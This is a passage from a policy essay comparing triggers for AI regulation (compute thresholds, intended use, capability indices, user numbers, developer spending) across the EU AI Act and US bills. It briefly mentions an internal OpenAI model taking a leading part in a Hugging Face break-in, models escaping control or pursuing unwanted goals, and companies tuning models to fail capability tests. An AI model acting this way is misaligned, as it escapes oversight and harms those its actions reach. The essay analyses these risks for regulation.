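Specialised models are a bigger problem for the argument. MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours when researchers set it to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. Some were known chemical weapons agents, and the program predicted that some of the new ones would be at least as deadly. Monitoring the largest chat models would not have revealed this danger.

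Early warning also works only if tests reveal the new ability and someone acts on the warning. Pistillo and colleagues accept that tests will miss some abilities. Smaller models that later gain the same ability may be below the threshold. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because that could bring in many older models. They prefer other regulatory tools, presumably including designation.

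### Article 55 and the limits of a crude filter

A crude filter is easy to defend if it only triggers further scrutiny. But a provider whose model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP takes on all the duties in Article 55 at once. Evaluating the model, assessing its risks and reporting incidents are forms of scrutiny, but the provider must also reduce the risks and keep the model secure, and it has to pay for security even if the model turns out to be harmless.

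Heim and Koessler acknowledge that these two duties may seem to go beyond what a compute threshold can justify. They accept security as a precaution, as long as the provider can relax it later. This is reasonable, because if a model is stolen before tests show that it is dangerous, nobody can undo the theft. On reducing risk, they argue that Article 55 need not demand the same measures from everyone, since a code of practice can tie the measures to evaluation results. This is also fairly convincing, because a provider that finds little risk should then need to do little to reduce it.

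They also reply that a provider can rebut the presumption. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that a provider whose evaluations showed no systemic risk could stop evaluating and drop its extra security. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines judge a rebuttal mainly by capability, so a leading model would probably still be classed as having systemic risk even if its provider's tests found no danger.

The timing also disadvantages the provider, because the rebuttal is due with the notice, usually before the provider has a finished model to test. Erben and colleagues concede that showing a model is harmless before it exists may be difficult, and suggest that providers could compare its design with those of existing models. This is much weaker evidence than the examination that was supposed to correct the filter's mistakes.

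How much these mistakes matter depends on how many companies the threshold covers. The drafters of the code of practice's safety and security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page. Companies at the frontier can afford an unnecessary evaluation. But as compute gets cheaper, the 10^25 FLOP threshold will cover smaller companies whose models are far behind the leaders, and they will have to either pay to meet all the duties or attempt a rebuttal. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would bring the Act closer to the narrow filter they defend.

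## The case for regulating uses rather than models

A compute threshold treats a model the same way whether people use it to plan holidays or to decide asylum claims. Supporters of use-based rules argue that people get hurt in particular settings, so legal duties should depend much more on what a system does in those settings than on how it was trained.

### The same software in different hands

Meyers and colleagues point out that customers can put the same facial recognition system to uses that the Act bans, uses that it classes as high-risk and uses that it leaves unregulated. If the system unlocks a phone, a mistake means the owner has to type in a code. If the police use it to search a crowd, a mistake can get an innocent person arrested, and even without mistakes it lets the state track people who have done nothing wrong. The training compute is the same in both cases, so a regulator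 cannot use it to tell them apart. Knowing the use also lets the provider test the system on a specific task.

The European Commission based its 2021 proposal on this reasoning. According to the proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum*, a system's classification depends on its specific purpose and how people use it, as well as on its function. The Commission borrowed this approach from product safety law. It had also considered requirements for every AI system, but limited them to high-risk systems to minimize compliance costs.

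The savings have been smaller than the Commission hoped. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act still overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that this year's amendments are mostly cosmetic. Use-based rules can be heavy for anyone whose system falls under a listed use, though they are light for everyone else. The duties for high-risk systems also do not apply yet, although those for models already do.

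### Newsom's veto

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models, and companies that supply the computing power to train them, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that the central question was whether to regulate models by the cost and amount of computation or by their actual risks.

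Governor Gavin Newsom's reasons for vetoing California's SB 1047 support regulating AI by its use. The bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and he objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. In the 30 days before the veto, he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks.

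This is a good objection to a law about discrimination or privacy, but a weaker one to a law about catastrophes. A model that writes shopping lists for one customer might still help another attack a power grid, and the bill's precautions concerned the second customer.

Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that a law covering only large models could give the public a false sense of security. His warning is an argument against compute thresholds. It does not favour use-based rules, though people often quote it that way, because a list of uses could miss a dangerous small model just as easily. A capability test would address the risk more directly.

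Newsom agreed with State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that California needed safety protocols before a disaster happened, and he wanted them to follow from evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. They disagreed much more about what should trigger legal duties than about whether developers should have to take precautions.

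### Rules that don't depend on how a model was built

Technological neutrality is the principle that a law should not favour one technology over another. The EU has applied it for years in telecoms, data protection and cybersecurity. Meyers and colleagues distinguish three versions of the principle, and a compute threshold is hard to reconcile with any of them.

One argument for regulating uses is that the law should treat products the same way if they do the same job. Under the Act's compute threshold, two chat models with equal abilities can fall on different sides of 10^25 FLOP because one developer found a way to train with less compute. Under use-based rules, developers of tools that rank job applicants have the same duties however they built them.

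The second version of the argument is that legislatures cannot rewrite a law every six months, so they should choose wording that will still work as technology changes. In 2002 the EU defined an electronic communications service as one that mainly conveys signals over a network, with ordinary telephone calls in mind. Internet calling services such as Skype fell outside the definition, although their customers were also making calls. Companies complained about the unequal treatment until a later law removed the distinction.

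The third version of the argument is that governments should not steer innovation. A fixed compute threshold gives a developer near it a reason to choose a training method that stays below it, even if another method would make a better product.

Meyers and colleagues allow exceptions to neutrality. They accept that a technical criterion can be justified if it is a reasonable proxy for risk, or if a more general rule would be too easy to game. They also note that small firms may find broadly worded rules harder to apply. Neutrality therefore cannot settle the argument by itself, because compute's lack of neutrality would matter little if compute tracked danger closely.

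The history of the Act also counts against the claim that use-based rules last longer. The Commission wanted its 2021 definition of AI to be as technology-neutral and future-proof as possible, though it attached a list of AI techniques that lawmakers later dropped. ChatGPT, released 19 months later, didn't fit the proposal, which assumed that each product would have a particular purpose. Assumptions about use can go out of date as quickly as technical ones, as the Skype case also shows.

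### Sparing research

Use-based rules let a researcher publish a model without guessing what others will do with it. If a company later turns the model into software for choosing tenants or marking exams, it takes on the duties that come with that use. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), an early compromise text, also excluded AI systems that serve only research and development, and the final Act has a similar exclusion.

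During the negotiations, developers of open models warned against putting duties on the models themselves. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* argued that a large company with a compliance department could cope with the proposed duties, but that independent researchers who share or improve models could not. Stability AI wanted duties in proportion to a model's use or intended use. It sells image generators, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The research group EleutherAI made a related argument in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, that open development lets other scientists reproduce results and helps smaller companies compete.

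The research argument is mostly an argument against duties for *all* models. Few university groups could afford to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from much of the paperwork. The few developers above the threshold can hardly claim to be too small to comply.

### The paper from France, Germany and Italy

In October 2023 Spain, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, circulated a plan with three tiers. All foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models, would have had transparency duties. "Very capable" ones, defined by computing power, would have had more, and a third tier would have covered widely used general-purpose systems (Hub France IA, 2023).

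France, Germany and Italy, the three largest EU economies, objected within weeks. They set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, which is an informal document that governments use to put forward a position for discussion. They argued mainly that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in how people apply AI systems. They opposed a stricter tier for some foundation models and did not want to impose untested rules on any of them.

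They proposed what they called mandatory self-regulation. Each developer would publish a model card, a document describing the model's capabilities and limits. It might include the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke its code of conduct. There would be no penalties at first. Governments could introduce them later if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches, but only after an observation period and an impact assessment.

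France, Germany and Italy did not fully follow their own principle of regulating uses rather than models. They wanted the codes of conduct to protect foundation models against abuse, and they listed security testing as something a model card might report. Both measures make little sense unless a model can be risky before anyone has built a product from it. The three governments mainly objected to binding duties and fines, partly for industrial reasons. They wanted European AI companies to emerge, and two existing ones, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had been pressing for lighter rules.

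Critics replied that codes without penalties would only be statements of good intentions. A group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure. The three governments lost the main argument, since the final Act has both binding duties and a stricter tier.

### Products with no single purpose

A law that regulates AI by its intended purpose is hard to apply to general-purpose models. The Council of the European Union's 2021 text addressed this by treating general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so selling one would trigger no duties under the Act. Anyone who put such a system to a particular purpose would become its provider, and the original developer would only have to cooperate.

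The Council was thinking of tools for translation, speech recognition and answering questions, which other companies would build into products. The solution seems to work less well for a chatbot that millions of people use directly. Each employer that used it to rank applicants would become a provider, while the company that made the chatbot and knew most about it would not. This still happens under the Act when a chatbot company clearly rules out use in hiring and an employer uses the chatbot for hiring anyway.

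AI agents make the problem worse. Suppose a manager tells an agent to fill a vacancy. It writes the advertisement, books a room for interviews, compares the applicants and perhaps negotiates a salary. Only some of these tasks are on the Act's list, and the provider may not know in advance which ones the agent will take on. According to Meyers and colleagues, the rules could change with each task, which would be hard to administer, or the provider could apply the high-risk rules to everything, including work that the Act never meant to cover.

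One suggestion is that an agent's deployer should carry more of the responsibility, because the deployer sets the agent's goals, permissions and limits. This makes sense when an employer gives an agent access to its personnel files, but it helps less if the agent does something that neither the employer nor the provider expected.

### Disclaimers

A provider can write "not for use in recruitment" in its terms and keep its chatbot out of the high-risk class, as long as its marketing is consistent with that exclusion. Supporters of use-based rules can fairly reply that the employer who ignores the warning causes the harm. But national authorities would then have to find thousands of offices whose use of a chatbot leaves little public trace, instead of dealing with one provider. The provider may also know from its own records that customers ignore the exclusion.

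A stricter rule would depend on what the provider did to prevent the forbidden use and give little weight to what it wrote. In 2026, lawmakers adopted such a rule for a different problem, the generation of intimate images.

### Small firms and other people's models

Suppose a firm with 15 employees builds a recruitment tool on a large company's model and finds that the tool marks down applicants with foreign names. The firm can test for this, change its instructions to the model or add its own correction. It usually cannot retrain the model, see the training data or find out why the problem exists. If 500 other firms use the same model, each may have to discover and patch the same fault.

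The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, which argued for including foundation models in the Act, says that more than 45,000 small and medium-sized digital companies supported doing so. The figure probably counts the members of a trade association rather than companies that each gave an opinion. Even so, it counts against the idea that duties on models hurt small businesses generally. These duties hurt small companies that train models, but may help the much larger number that build on them.

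The best reply is that a model's maker can owe its customers information and help without being subject to a separate regime. Article 25 already requires a written agreement between suppliers and the providers of high-risk systems. Meyers and colleagues would go further and require every company involved to share what the others need to deal with problems after release. They point out that, under the present rules, the provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the authorities but has no specific duty to tell the companies that build on the model.

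Sharing information would help a great deal with ordinary faults. But it would not oblige the model's maker to look for faults that no customer has noticed, and a small firm has little power to insist on it in a contract.

### Dangers that are on no list

Using a chatbot to make nerve agents is a misuse, because no company markets one for that purpose. Foreseeable misuse cannot make a system high-risk. Adding weapons to Annex III would change little, because providers would still not intend that use and attackers would not comply with the conformity requirements. The Commission also could not add weapons by delegated act, since it can add uses only within the annex's existing areas.

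A reasonable argument for regulating uses is that a model's advice does no damage until a person acts on it, so the law can punish the attacker and control the dangerous materials. The law already handles the information in chemistry textbooks this way. This approach is probably enough for most crimes, but it works badly when a single success could kill thousands of people, because punishment comes afterwards and may not deter the attacker. An employer that breaks the hiring rules can pay a fine and compensate the applicants, but nothing comparable is possible after an epidemic.

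Loss of control is even harder for a law about uses to address. A model might pursue something its developer and users do not want, so there may be no human purpose to regulate. The internal OpenAI model that played a leading part in the Hugging Face break-in had no customers, sales material or instructions for use that could have established an intended purpose, so the list of high-risk uses does not cover it.

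I expect a defender of use-based rules to accept that a few very capable models need rules of their own. They can still hold that uses should decide the duties for hiring, credit and policing.

### The ban on AI-made intimate images

The 2026 amendments include a trigger that falls between a system's purpose and its capabilities. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), from 2 December the Act bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The Act also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

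A ban limited to intended purpose would have covered apps that advertise themselves as a way to undress people in photographs. It would have missed a general image generator that does the same thing on request. The European Parliament and Council therefore gave the ban two alternative tests for providers. A provider may not sell or otherwise supply a system if producing such material is its intended purpose. It also may not do so if both of these conditions hold:

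- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this, and that correct misuse once someone has observed or reported it.

The table applies the tests to four imaginary products.

| Product | Is the material its purpose? | Is the material foreseeable? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Does the ban apply to the provider? |
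|---|---|---|---|---|
| App that advertises undressing people in photos | Yes | Yes | Makes no difference | Yes |
| General image generator that forbids such images only in its terms of service | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same generator with filters that reliably block them, and staff who act on reports | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Image generator that could make them only after substantial retraining | No | No | Makes no difference | No |

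In the second row, a disclaimer would not be enough for the provider to comply, because the law requires technical measures. The rule is narrower for users, who break it only if they use the system for the purpose of making the banned material. Someone who gets such an image by accident does not break it.

Much depends on the words "reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably". Kitson gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). Both are easier to maintain on a company's own servers than in a model that anyone can download. If a user can delete the filter from a downloaded image generator in a minute, a court might decide that the provider never had a reliable safeguard. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar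 sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The ban is only days old, so it has no enforcement record yet.

### Could the same test work elsewhere?

A rule with the same structure could be written for AI systems that give substantial help with building a biological weapon. It would apply whatever the provider claimed to be selling, and it could cover a small specialised system as well as a large chatbot. A provider with good safeguards would be free to sell. For closed products already on sale, such a rule looks better than either a list of uses or a compute threshold.

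Intimate images are an unusually easy case, though. An inspector can type in a request and look at the result. A picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, but a cautious provider can avoid that question by blocking all sexual images of identifiable people. In biology, the same answer may help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker, and it can take a specialist to judge whether it helps either. An attacker could also spread the work over a hundred questions that each look harmless. Applying the rule would require expert evaluations to decide what counts as foreseeable help, and providers would be less certain whether they were complying.

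The test would fit hiring badly for a different reason. Ranking applicants is legal, and the harm comes from ranking them inaccurately or unfairly, so there is no forbidden output for a filter to block. If lawmakers classed as high-risk any chatbot that people could foreseeably use to rank applicants, most providers would probably stop their chatbots from comparing CVs at all, even for a jobseeker asking which of two drafts was better. The existing approach, with duties for products offered for hiring and strict treatment of inconsistent marketing, seems preferable here.

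So the test should extend most easily to other outputs that are easy to recognise and harmful in almost any setting, such as a cloned voice that impersonates a named person to a bank. It could also supplement the rules for more serious dangers, but it would be hard to use in place of the compute threshold. It applies only when somebody supplies or uses a system, and a model that escapes its developer's control during testing may cause harm before then.

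It is well known that image generators can make nude pictures, so no provider can claim surprise. But a new ability to find software flaws or design toxins may stay hidden until someone runs the right tests. Article 55 requires providers to run them for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If duties depended only on foreseeability, a provider that had tested very little could say it had foreseen nothing, and the regulator would have to prove afterwards that it should have known.

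## The case for capability, number of users or company size as the trigger

Intended use and training compute are both proxies for the harm an AI system could do. Critics have proposed three other triggers: what a model can do, how many people use it, and how much its developer spends or earns. Each tracks some dangers better than compute does, but American legislators have kept a compute threshold and added a test of company size.

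### One score from many tests

The AI Act already makes capability the legal test for the systemic-risk class, but the Commission has no official way to measure it. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining a model's results on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single number, which the regulator would compare with the number for a chosen reference model.

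Their worked example uses four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, each with ten possible answers. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH level 5 is the hardest part of a set of maths problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. For real use, they would add two tests of how well a model works as an agent.

Models that do well on one of these benchmarks usually do well on the others. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, uses that overlap to compress the four scores into one:

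1. Put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The example has 33 models.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread, so that no benchmark dominates just because its scores vary more.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. This is the first principal component, which Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret as general capability.
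4. Use the same weights to score any new model.

With scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, the result is

Index = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

where G is the model's score on GPQA-diamond, P its score on MMLU-Pro, M its score on MATH level 5 and H its score on HumanEval.

An index of zero is the average for the 33 models. Although the weights in the formula differ, each standardised benchmark contributes about a quarter of the total, so a plain average of the four scores would produce a similar ranking. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer something close to this average for regulators who want a simpler index. The full index accounts for 69% of the variation in the standardised scores.

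Under this method, a model has high-impact capabilities if its index is at least as high as the reference model's. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has an index of 0.99. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach that level. The table shows six of the 33.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Index | Reaches the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 | Yes |
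| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | Yes |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 | No |

The index and the compute threshold classify two of these models differently. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP but scores below the index's cut-off. DeepSeek-V3 scores well above the cut-off, although its training compute was only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula. If the legal duties are meant to depend on what models can do, the compute threshold misclassifies both.

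However, the index only ranks models, so the regulator still has to choose a reference model, on legal, policy and risk grounds, to decide which ones count as "the most advanced". That choice is about as arbitrary as choosing 10^25. Mistral Large missed the cut-off by 0.05, a gap that three or four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond's 198 questions could have closed.

Hobbhahn and colleagues found that removing any one of the four benchmarks reverses the order of only about 4% of the pairs of models in the ranking. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, which seems right for the ranking as a whole. But a legal trigger depends on the models close to the threshold, where a few reversals could decide which companies have to comply.

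The data also contain obvious errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, supposedly solved 73% of the hardest maths problems, far more than GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept and say a real version would need to be much more rigorous. DeepSeek-R1's result still matters for the policy because it shows that one badly chosen test setting can make a leading model look harmless.

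### Saturated tests and deliberate failure

A benchmark no longer separates the best models once they all get nearly everything right. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum score. They thought HumanEval might already be saturated by May 2025. To address this, they propose reviewing the benchmarks, the reference model and the test procedures every six months.

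Even a review every six months may be too slow. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, defined as how long a skilled person would need. Vanschoren (2025) reported in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the length more than triples between reviews. Each review could also move models out of the class, so providers would have to plan for duties that might change twice a year.

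Companies can also train a model to do well or badly on a known test. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions for either purpose, and expect statistical checks and whistleblowers to expose some cheating. If the regulator got a better result than the provider with the same methods, the regulator's result would count.

They also expect companies to protect their reputations, since customers would take a low score as a sign that the model is weak. This should work quite well to deter a company from making its best chatbot look mediocre. It would do less to stop a company from lowering a score by the two points that put a model over the threshold, and it wouldn't deter a company that keeps the model for its own use.

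Secret test questions would make cheating harder, but then providers couldn't run the full test to check in advance whether their models meet the trigger. Using compute as the trigger avoids most of this trade-off between predictability and resistance to manipulation.

Cost is a smaller problem because the proposal tests models in stages. A model that scores below a threshold on MMLU-Pro (65%, as an illustration) needs no further tests. Only models that reach that threshold and also do well enough on the science and maths questions go on to the expensive agent tests.

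No test design can solve the problem of timing, since a provider can test a model only after training it.

Even supporters of a capability trigger hesitate to rely on it alone. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls capability evaluations the best metric but concedes that benchmarks saturate and change too often to provide legal certainty. It asks the Commission to make them an optional alternative to compute and to raise the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP. An optional test would mostly help providers, who could use whichever measure kept their model out of the class. Providers above the threshold can already submit benchmark results to try to rebut the presumption.

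### Testing for danger directly

A model's general ability does not show whether it would help somebody build a weapon. Vanschoren therefore proposes adding safety benchmarks, which test for particular kinds of harmful behaviour. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, an AI tries to persuade another AI to hand over money. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, measures how often a model gives dangerous answers to prompts in 12 categories of hazard. Many models do so for more than 10% of the prompts.

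Under Vanschoren's plan, every general-purpose model would undergo cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model would then undergo specialised tests, for example on biological weapons, if it scored above a minimum, showed warning signs or was meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis. In 2025, Vanschoren considered the cybersecurity tests fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage.

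The plan leaves open whether a model must be both highly capable and unsafe to belong in the class. Requiring both would make the class narrower than under Article 51, where high-impact capabilities are enough. If either were enough, the law could cover an otherwise average chat model that is dangerously good at biology, the sort Vanschoren worries about. But such a model might never be given the biology tests, because the first stage doesn't measure that ability.

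Another difficulty is that some safety benchmarks measure a developer's safeguards. A model may pass AILuminate because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and a user who removes that training can then get dangerous answers. The Commission doesn't count safeguards when it classifies models, so a good safety score should not take a model out of the systemic-risk class, though a bad one could bring it in.

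The objection I find most persuasive comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the think tank Carnegie. If discovering a dangerous property triggers legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for it or disclose it, and the public depends heavily on developers for this information. A compute threshold avoids the problem because it obliges the provider to test before anyone knows the results. Safety tests therefore seem better suited to deciding what a provider must do about its model than to deciding whether the law applies to it.

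### Counting users

Some harms depend much more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. Suppose a chatbot's slightly slanted answers change the mind of one user in a thousand on some political question. It would change ten minds if it had 10,000 users, but 50,000 if it had 50 million, all in the same direction.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, give examples of this kind of harm. A popular model might repeat gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, treat American customs as normal everywhere, or spread a mistake about climate change. They don't think wide use alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they believe these milder harms are almost certainly happening already, while the probability of catastrophes from highly capable models is disputed. An old, cheap model inside a popular messaging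 app could cause these milder harms with far less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

Annex XIII includes user numbers among the criteria for designation but doesn't explain how to count them. Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact with a model directly, such as by typing a question into a chatbot, and exclude those who just read an article the chatbot wrote. Counting those readers would make nearly everyone on the internet a user of every major model.

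Each month, whoever makes a model available would report three figures for it:

- registered users who sent it more than a set number of requests through a website or app
- IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) that did so without registering
- customers who sent more than that number through an API, the connection that lets other software use the model

The regulator would then add up the figures from every company that offers the same model, including those that host an open model somebody else trained. A firm that builds an app on an API might appear as one customer while serving a million people, so it would have to report its own users too. Some people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues consider this negligible. They leave people who run a model privately on their own computers out of the count.

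They reject easier ways to measure use. Downloads and online mentions measure popularity instead. Surveys are unreliable because people may know that they use ChatGPT but rarely know which model and version they are using.

Röttger and colleagues suggest two thresholds. Companies with thousands of users, of which there might be hundreds, would report how many users they have. Reach would count towards systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. They give no exact figures because nobody has the necessary data, and they would collect reports for several months before setting the thresholds.

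Like a capability test, a user count would trigger legal duties late. A company with a popular chatbot can switch 50 million people to a new model in a day, but the regulator wouldn't see the number until the next monthly report. For gradual harms such as bias, a month's delay probably matters little.

A larger problem is that the duties in Article 55 were not designed for these harms. For example, protecting a model against theft does not reduce stereotypes in the stories it writes. Röttger and colleagues reply that most of the third draft of the code of practice is general enough to cover bias, since a provider can test for bias and report the results as it would for any other risk. But they acknowledge that the code's four main risks all come from frontier capabilities. If lawmakers want to regulate popular models because of bias, they should probably write separate duties for them. They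 would also have to deal with Article 3, which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators should stop trying to pick out dangerous models and regulate the companies that build the most advanced ones. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.)

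Some advocates of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare these companies to banks. A regulator can approve a medicine as a product, because a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous if its maker later runs into trouble. A bank account, however, can become unsafe overnight if the bank fails. A chatbot that millions of people use is more like the bank account, since its safety depends on how the company monitors it, updates it and defends it against new attacks.

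Many of the dangers they describe don't belong to any single model:

- A foreign government steals an unpublished training method and uses it to build a powerful model of its own.
- An employee sabotages the systems that the company relies on for safety.
- A company quietly abolishes the internal committee that was supposed to stop risky projects.
- A capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons works with a much weaker model that has it.
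- Hundreds of small models, each below any compute threshold, work on one task together.

A rule about the developer could require it to manage all of these, most of which a rule about individual models would miss. It would also make some arguments about compute unnecessary. Suppose a large model produces a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a small model below the threshold. Lawyers could argue about whether the small model inherits the large one's legal status, but the answer would make no difference if the duties fell on the developer.

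This approach could also cover internal models, such as the one OpenAI blamed for much of the Hugging Face break-in. A law that regulated OpenAI as a developer would apply whether or not the company had put that model on the market.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that companies and their budgets change more slowly than training methods, so legislators would have to update a trigger based on the company less often. It would also spare start-ups if the threshold was high enough.

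### Companies that would escape

The proposal's sparing of start-ups is also its weakness. A firm could rent the chips for ten training runs of 10^25 FLOP, pay its staff well and still spend far less than $1 billion a year. A company that makes only biology models could also spend far less than that. Röttger and colleagues considered using company size to decide which firms should report their user numbers, but rejected it because even a small firm may have many users.

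Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their trigger for the frontier, where developers spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and would leave other problems to other laws. That is reasonable as long as dangerous abilities remain expensive to develop. If better methods make them cheap, a company-based trigger will fail much as a compute threshold would, because both largely measure how much money a developer can spend.

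Spending is also hard to establish. The sample rule counts only research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason about as well as a typical person or better. A company with many AI projects would have to decide which salaries and experiments fit that description, and it would have an incentive to count as few as possible.

Revenue, the test American legislators chose, is easier to check than spending because it appears in the company's accounts. But a spending test would cover new laboratories that a revenue test would miss, since they can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before they have anything to sell.

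### What American legislators chose

California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 combined a compute threshold with a minimum training cost. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), one complaint was that the threshold could not adapt to new metrics, so the law might cover routine models and miss small, efficient ones. Later state bills relied more on transparency and less on liability, but most kept the threshold.

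California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to the bill's definition of a large developer, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised the figure to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, according to the committee's September 2025 analysis.

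New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar compute threshold, but also a minimum compute cost of $100 million and a rule for distilled models, which are small models that learn from the outputs of a large one. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado explains that amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost test and the distillation rule with California's wording. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. All three laws had been enacted by October, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

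The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft in Congress, followed the same pattern. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would have required developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft also set a revenue threshold for ordinary "frontier developers".

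The FRONTIER Act followed in July. It covered any company that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it counted substantial later modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Its duties increased with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It had three classes of developer, one more than the June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

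The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill aimed at very large harms, defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

By early December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues give no compute or revenue figures for any of the three, so it is unclear from their comparison whether the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the July threshold.

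| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Compute threshold | Company test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption that the provider can rebut; the Commission can designate models below it | None |
| California SB 53 | Law | 10^26 operations | Strictest duties only with revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Law | 10^26 operations | Same as California |
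| Illinois SB 315 | Law | 10^26 operations | Same as California |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for large developers, and a separate revenue threshold for other frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Since revised | 10^26 operations | Duties increase with the developer's size |
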